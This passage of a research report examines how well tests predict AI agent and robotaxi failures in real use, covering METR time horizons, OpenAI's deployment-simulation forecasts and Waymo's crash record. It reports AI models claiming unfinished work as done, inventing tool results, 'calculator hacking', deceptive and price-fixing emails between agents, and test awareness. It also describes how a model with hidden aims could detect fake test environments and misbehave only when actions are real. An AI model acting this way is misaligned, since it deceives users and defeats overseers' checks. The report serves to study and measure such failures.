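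To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. These errors were artificial, but accuracy had already declined before any were inserted, so the experiment identifies a cause of a real failure. A test that restarts the agent at every step would miss this failure.

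Earlier mistakes still affected larger models, but had little effect on models trained to reason before answering. One of these reasoning models, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These are 2025 models doing simple sums, so we can infer little from the numbers about a current agent's work. But the results show that the link between performance on short and long tasks can change with the type of model.

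### Predicting long tasks from short ones

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has the largest body of data on real tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. (For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.) A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

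$$\text{success}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can run.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested an even simpler account. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, provided it has got that far, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The agent's horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

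Ord's account lets a tester predict an AI agent's success on long tasks from its success on short ones. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. With a constant hazard rate, it would succeed half the time on tasks of about 47 minutes, and METR's estimate was 59 minutes. METR derived both of its figures from one curve fitted to short and long tasks together, so this wasn't a prediction made in advance. The failures were also ordinary ones on tasks that people can do, rather than ones researchers had built in. The match is still good for such a crude rule, and it is evidence that results on shorter tasks carry information about longer ones.

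Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks outside METR's tests. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families and found lower success on tasks that needed more actions, though it warns that length may not be the cause.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. A reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter $k$ for whether the hazard falls ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$). As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, every model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6. The difference is small near the horizon and large away from it:

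| Task length | Success with constant hazard | Success with $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability, the longest task it could do 99% of the time would take a person about ten minutes under a constant hazard, but only 37 seconds with $k=0.6$. Ord calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which is a problem because many jobs need at least 99% reliability.

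Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't establish whether the hazard falls as an agent works through a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half a half-life of 8 hours. The agent then completes 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would give only 34% (58% squared) at two hours, so the hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Success declines slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

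Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant for every task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, which is 45% of the time in the example. The horizon for four successes out of four should likewise be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, so repeated runs have the same outcome more often than they would under a constant hazard.

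That could mean the hazard rises within a task, the opposite of what Ord now believes, or that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models suggest that the hazard does not fall on METR's older set of tasks, but on the newer set the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of these estimates rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Settling this would require experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

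METR's curve predicts reasonably well how an agent will do on a new task from the same mix of tasks, but it predicts poorly what happens when a company lets one agent work twice as long on the same job.

### The top of METR's range

The curve is least reliable for the most capable models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. The task set that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, according to METR's March review of its modelling choices (METR, 2026). METR now warns that any horizon estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

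The March review shows how much the estimates can change. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to just over 7 when the publicly available tasks were left out. When the reviewer instead counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The fitted curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the curve and raise the estimated horizon.

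Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times may inflate the estimates by a similar amount, though METR can't rule out a much larger effect or none. Which tasks happen to be in the set creates the largest uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

A change in the type of work matters far more. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, so a two-hour horizon in software would correspond to one to three minutes of that work. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and most real jobs are messier than its tests.

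### Does the curve cover harm?

METR's curve measures whether agents finish their tasks. An agent that gives up harmlessly and one that destroys a customer's files both count as failures, while one that finishes by deceiving somebody may count as a success. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores, but the curve doesn't show how often it happens at each task length.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested models at least 30 times on each question or task. It separated consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, from inconsistent ones, where the answer changes between runs. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the inconsistent share of errors grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The share was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter ones at the same science question or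 coding task, even though success rates were similar.

These were ordinary benchmark errors that nobody had induced. They suggest that failures in long tasks will often look like accidents, and that seeing one failure will help testers less in predicting the next. However, the share of inconsistent errors does not measure how often harm occurs, so harmful behaviour could become more or less common as that share grows.

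*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations in which AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year and could email each other. The agents were instructed to make a profit, and deception was neither encouraged nor forbidden. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the largest group, though some may have been honest mistakes.

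The researchers set up the competition but did not induce the misbehaviour, so the 12.6% is better evidence of what agents do unprompted than a rate from a model trained to misbehave. However, it applies to only one simulated market. A model's profit rank didn't predict its rate of misaligned emails, and events during a run mattered more. Low stock multiplied the odds of a misaligned email by 1.58. Receiving a misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. A short test with full shelves and honest competitors would include neither condition.

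## Forecasts of chatbot failures checked after release

The experiments so far compare one test with another. Checking whether a test predicts failures in use requires recording a forecast before the model's release and counting the failures afterwards. Williams and colleagues have done this at OpenAI for several versions of ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations people had with the current model and has the next model write the reply.

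### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. *Sample.* The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. *Regenerate.* The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as the researchers can make them.
3. *Audit.* An automated search looks through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
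4. *Estimate.* The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, the same graders go through the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

A random sample of real messages roughly matches the mix found in use, so the researchers don't have to reweight it or guess what people will ask. The simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

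The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It leaves out Enterprise accounts, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use and may not hold for the rest of OpenAI's traffic.

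GPT-5 graded the replies both before and after release. This makes the forecast and observed rates comparable, but it hides any error the grader makes in both periods. If GPT-5 misses half of all invented facts each time, the two rates can match exactly even though both are half the true rate.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. The first nine rows concern the model's conduct, and the other 11 concern harmful content.

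| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents facts as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
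| Asks needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search ("calculator hacking") | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| States in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
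| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Unsafe help involving self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforces delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fifteen of the simulation's 20 forecasts came within a factor of two of the outcome. Twelve were too low, the more dangerous error, and seven were too high. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would have put 13 within a factor of two, with a worst miss of about fivefold, compared with 21-fold for the simulation.

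### The frozen forecast

Williams and colleagues preregistered their GPT-5.4 study, filing their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. They filed a first forecast on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised forecast, the one in the table, on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

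They preregistered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.
- It would also do better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real user prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.
- GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above about 3 cases in 100,000.

Challenging Prompts give failure percentages on difficult cases, so the researchers had to convert them into failure rates in use. For each kind of content, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate in three earlier models. With only three points per line, this baseline was easier to beat than one fitted to more data would have been.

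For the first two hypotheses, the table shows *p*, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were better. A small *p* is evidence that the simulation is better.

| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecast, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
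| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed a programming error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecast, and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7). Both errors had favoured the simulation. The researchers published the corrections, which is a reason to trust their account, although only OpenAI has the private conversations needed to check it. They already knew the outcomes when they made the corrections, so they do not treat the final 0.047 as confirming the second hypothesis. The forecast made entirely before the release supported neither the first hypothesis nor the second.

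The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. A behaviour at the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations checked, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This calculation assumes that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times.

Only one case supports that assumption. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later run of the audit on simulated conversations showed that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. But this was an easy case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

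The summary gives the method's limit as one case in 200,000 messages, well below the paper's threshold. The lower figure probably refers to behaviours already on the list, which the graders can count even if they appear only once or twice. With either limit, the method could miss many failures in a service as heavily used as ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues suggest adding directed sampling, described earlier, to find rarer failures.

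### Direction and size of the changes

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues made these predictions by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so that a bias affecting both would cancel. Across three releases and the nine kinds of content that Challenging Prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

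Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. The prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change, but the real rates changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate would fall by a third and the real rate rose by two thirds.

A forum post by Williams and colleagues gives these results as 92% against 54% and attributes them to the GPT-5.4 study. But according to the paper, only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the other nine after the fact. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither was much better than chance.

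Across 60 pairs, forecast and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that comes from stable differences between behaviours, such as fabricated facts being far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the table give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

This is why the comparison with the previous rates matters. The preregistered score for a forecast $p$, when the graders find $K$ failures in $N$ replies, is

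$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

A lower score is better. If the real rate $q = K/N$ and the forecast rate $p$ are both small, a wrong forecast adds a penalty of about $q\ln(q/p) - q + p$. This penalty grows with both how common the failure is and the size of the error. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts therefore added a larger penalty than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking (about 105 against 73, in units of one per 100,000).

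The simulation predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours better than the previous rates did, but its average score was slightly worse. It predicted the rate of invented tool results almost exactly, whereas GPT-5.2's rate was less than a third of the correct figure. The simulation's worse score on fabricated facts cancelled that gain, and its worse score on calculator hacking made its average the worse of the two.

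Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer would most want to know about the large changes. However, sorting the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because using the old rates means forecasting no change, which is bound to be far off wherever a large change occurred. The sorting also can't be done before release, when nobody knows which behaviours will change most.

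### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed or because the simulation did not reproduce the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying its own conversations:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, replayed}} \times \frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, replayed}}{\text{real rate}}$$

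GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every term. The first fraction measures the error from the change in conversations, and the second measures the error from the unfaithful environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. OpenAI's summary gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger, which understates the 21-fold error in the paper.

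This is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. If a new tool changed how people used ChatGPT, old conversations could be much less useful for predicting failures.

The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled GPT-5.2's conversations from a period of more than seven weeks, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

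### A test with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Three GPT-5 models wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

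The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the comparison to five models and 19 behaviours. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one but not to guarantee a particular rate.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours they link to agent tasks than for the others. The six include calculator hacking, invented tool results and false claims of finished work. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

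The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned conduct. Six of the eight behaviours in that group are the agent-related ones, and an error expressed as this kind of ratio can't be less than 1, so a 37-fold error for those six should make the group's average much higher than 3.6. Sheahan and Carroll do not explain the calculation, so the 37 is best read as a sign that the forecasts were much worse for the agent-related behaviours.

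The post and the paper also give different figures for how much the error grows when the grader can't read the model's private reasoning, as outsiders usually can't. In the paper, the average error for misaligned conduct rises from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. In the post, it rises from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences between the post and the paper to the extra models they included.

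Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because WildChat picks up a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as poor refusals. They also could not check the ranking against real use, because they didn't have the other companies' private data.

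### When a model recognises the test

Replayed conversations have another advantage, which is that they look like real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate run of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
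| The model's reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests ranged from mathematics contests to scenarios meant to elicit deception. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise them mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

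Recognising a test does not always change the result. GPT-5.2 identified 99.9% of the records from one mathematics contest as tests, but being graded probably does not change how a model solves an equation. Recognition is more likely to affect results in tests of deception and sabotage. In one such test, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested 44% of the time, and across these tests graders more often judged that this awareness had affected the model's decisions.

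The similar rates for real and simulated conversations do not prove that a model can't tell them apart, because GPT-5.2 judged each record separately instead of picking the simulated one from a pair. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested that awareness was slightly lower in the simulation because tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can make a model suspicious, are more common in real use unless testers simulate the tools as well.

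Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that honesty rose by about 5% and deception fell by about 12% when 371 role-playing prompts were reworded to resemble real use. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than the test result.

The problem may be growing. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that models' awareness of being tested rose during training at more than one company. In one short training run, it rose even after researchers removed the examples that showed it. Anthropic reduced this awareness across ten models by rewriting Petri's scenarios to be more plausible and filtering out unrealistic ones.

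Transformer reports that by September 2026, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found little misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not count the result as substantial evidence either way. The same article describes Astra's reasoning as much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This matters for deployment simulation because several of its graders rely on the model's reasoning to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake.

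### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Better-written tests can't remove every difference between testing and real use. A test of an untrusted model must prevent it from doing serious damage, while a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* argues that a model with a hidden harmful aim could exploit this difference by looking for signs that its actions have real consequences and misbehaving only when it finds them.

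Suppose a company tests an agent that pays invoices. The testers can't let it empty a real bank account, so they connect it to a fake one. If the agent can discover that the account is fake, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do with real money. The testers also can't measure how well it would recognise a real account without giving it one. In the terms used earlier for reweighting, there is no overlap, because the test can never include the opportunities that matter most.

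The argument applies to models that choose when to misbehave. Most of OpenAI's 20 behaviours don't require such a choice. For example, a chatbot may invent a fact whether or not its answer has consequences. The shift therefore doesn't cast doubt on the chat forecasts, though their success isn't evidence about hidden aims either.

Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tools convincing, using about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A second model imitated the tools' responses. It had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids.

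The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, so a different judge might do better. The judge also read finished records, whereas an agent can investigate as it works. The agent could change something on an outside service and check later whether the change was still there. A simulator with read-only access could not make that change, so its later responses would have to show the change as if it had been made.

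OpenAI already uses this approach before releases. The system card that accompanies its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. For agent work, Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but not the rates that followed, so the agent version of the approach has not been checked after release as the chat version has.

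*Bounding eval awareness* proposes another reply, which uses trusted experts in place of the untrusted model. The experts work in two settings, an imitation of the test and one with real powers, such as submitting jobs to a computing cluster and exploring the internet, and try to work out which one they are in. The researchers then train a classifier, built on the untrusted model, to tell the records of the two settings apart, because models can notice clues in text that people miss. If neither the experts nor the classifier can distinguish the settings, a model of roughly expert ability probably couldn't either.

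According to the proposal itself, this limit might not hold. A model might use subtle clues to decide where to look next, while the experts explore without that help and the classifier receives only what they found. The exercise would also be expensive, and it could not set a limit for a model far more capable than the experts.

A commenter on the proposal also objects that a model needing only one good opportunity can wait for a situation too elaborate for anyone to have faked. A billion uses may include a few such situations, and a much smaller number of tests can't show how convincing the most convincing one will be. Extrapolating from the most extreme test cases, as Jones and colleagues did for harmful prompts, would not solve this, because their method requires the test cases and the later ones to come from the same source.

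## The road record of robotaxis as they expanded

Robotaxis have the longest public record of staged deployment, and only Waymo's is detailed enough to compare cities. According to Waymo's online safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo had driverless cars in 15 US cities.

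More than 80% of those miles date from after 2024, and they span many software versions and at least two generations of the driving system. Waymo pools the miles because smaller groups would give less precise rates. The total is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation about deaths, but that calculation assumed a single unchanging system. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

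### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The main outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The driverless mileage figures come from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage data.

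During those years, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' robotaxis and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and counted both groups. This may overcount robotaxi crashes, because the federal records mention police involvement in only 68% of the "yes" cases and 42% of the "maybe" cases.

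The human crash rates came from police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates. The comparison left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet carry the public, but the two groups still drove on different roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The San Francisco comparison also includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area. Nobody had the human mileage data needed to adjust for speed limit or weather. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

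Waymo's own researchers have published similar comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. For the comparison covering 56.7 million miles, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives reductions of 85% for suspected serious injuries, 92% for pedestrian crashes and 96% for intersection crashes. The researchers concentrate on injuries and airbag deployments, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. They also weight the human benchmark toward the districts where Waymo drives most. They assume that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the human injury rate by 47%.

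The choice of human benchmark can matter a great deal. In Phoenix, the institute puts the human rate at 1.33 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo puts it at 1.95, a difference explained almost entirely by the allowance for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, the institute's human rate is 1.27 and Waymo's is 6.71. The same allowance would raise the institute's rate only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from Waymo's use of drivers on dense city streets instead of across the whole region. Those drivers are the better match for where Waymo's cars drive, but using them helps explain why Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the reduction is 76% using the institute's figures.

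Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers. Waymo lists the study as still under peer review.

### Crash rates in new cities

Crash rates by city are the most direct test of whether a good record in one place carries over to another. The second column below covers all crashes the institute counted up to the end of 2024. The other columns give Waymo's figures up to June 2026, in crashes per million miles, with the human benchmark after the slash.

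| City | All crashes, Waymo against human drivers | Crashes with an injury | Crashes with an airbag deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 3% higher | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
| Atlanta | Not included | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 |

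Austin's poor figure in the second column comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. After 21 million miles, Waymo's injury rate in Austin was 84% below the human benchmark.

The airbag column is the best evidence that the crash rate carried over to new cities. Waymo's rate stayed between 0.23 and 0.32 per million miles in all five cities, although the human rate was more than twice as high in the most dangerous city as in the safest. At Phoenix's rate, Waymo would have had 2.6 such crashes in its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and it had about two. That is too few to estimate Atlanta's rate precisely, but there is no sign of a large increase.

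The overall figure of 68% doesn't depend on a favourable mix of cities either. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64, or 67% fewer.

The rate also held as the fleet grew. After the first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people typically report to the police. That was too few to show the cars were safer than human drivers, but the later rate of 1.28 per million miles is well within that count's margin of error. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over more than 220 million miles. Three months and about 50 million miles later, the figure was still 82%. A running total changes slowly, but if the benchmark stayed the same, the rounded figures imply a reduction of roughly 80% to 85% in the new miles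 alone.

On surface streets, Waymo's average crash rate in its earlier cities predicted its rate in later ones well. But the comparison covers only the five cities with enough miles, and none of them has much snow. Waymo also prepares for each city before opening service there, as the hospitals did when they adjusted the sepsis model to their own patients. The record is therefore evidence that the whole process, including the local preparation, carries over to new cities. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

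The crash rate is also a slow way to detect a new fault in the car. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. If that number had doubled, the total would have risen to 74, an increase of 16%. The rate depends mostly on how often other people make mistakes and how well the car avoids them, and both may stay about the same from one city to the next even when a serious new fault appears.

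### Cruise and disengagement counts

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was expanding at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. Teoh and colleagues count this crash and Uber's in Tempe as the two that each ended a company's programme. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later announced a consent order because Cruise had not fully reported what happened.

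It is hard to say whether Cruise's earlier record contained any warning signs. The institute's researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported, 38 of them in 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage. The Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

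Without mileage and crash data from driverless service, outsiders often used counts of disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode and a person takes over. These counts are poor evidence of safety, and California has stopped collecting them in their old form. A company that tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to wait until danger is obvious might record one disengagement every 50,000 miles, while a company that tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt might record one every 5,000. The first company's disengagement rate would be ten times lower, but its car could still be more dangerous.

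The count also ends when the company removes the driver, which is when the public most needs a safety record. Individual disengagements can still be useful. If a test driver brakes because the car is about to pass a stopped school bus, engineers learn about a specific fault, but a yearly total does not distinguish that takeover from hundreds of trivial ones.

### Failures that came with expansion

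Waymo's crash rates stayed low, but its cars failed in several situations that earlier driving had not prompted the company to address. Most of these failures led to a recall, which for a software fault usually means an over-the-air update.

| Situation | Vehicles | First remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Nearly 3,000 under investigation | Software update in late 2025 | Most of the violations came after it |
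| Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 recalled | Weather limits and map changes in April 2026 | Permanent repair still in development in May |
| Closed freeway lanes | 3,871 recalled in June 2026 | Pause in freeway service until the summer | At least 11 more incidents, then a recall of 4,488 |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 recalled in November 2026 | Software update, complete by 6 November | Too recent to judge |

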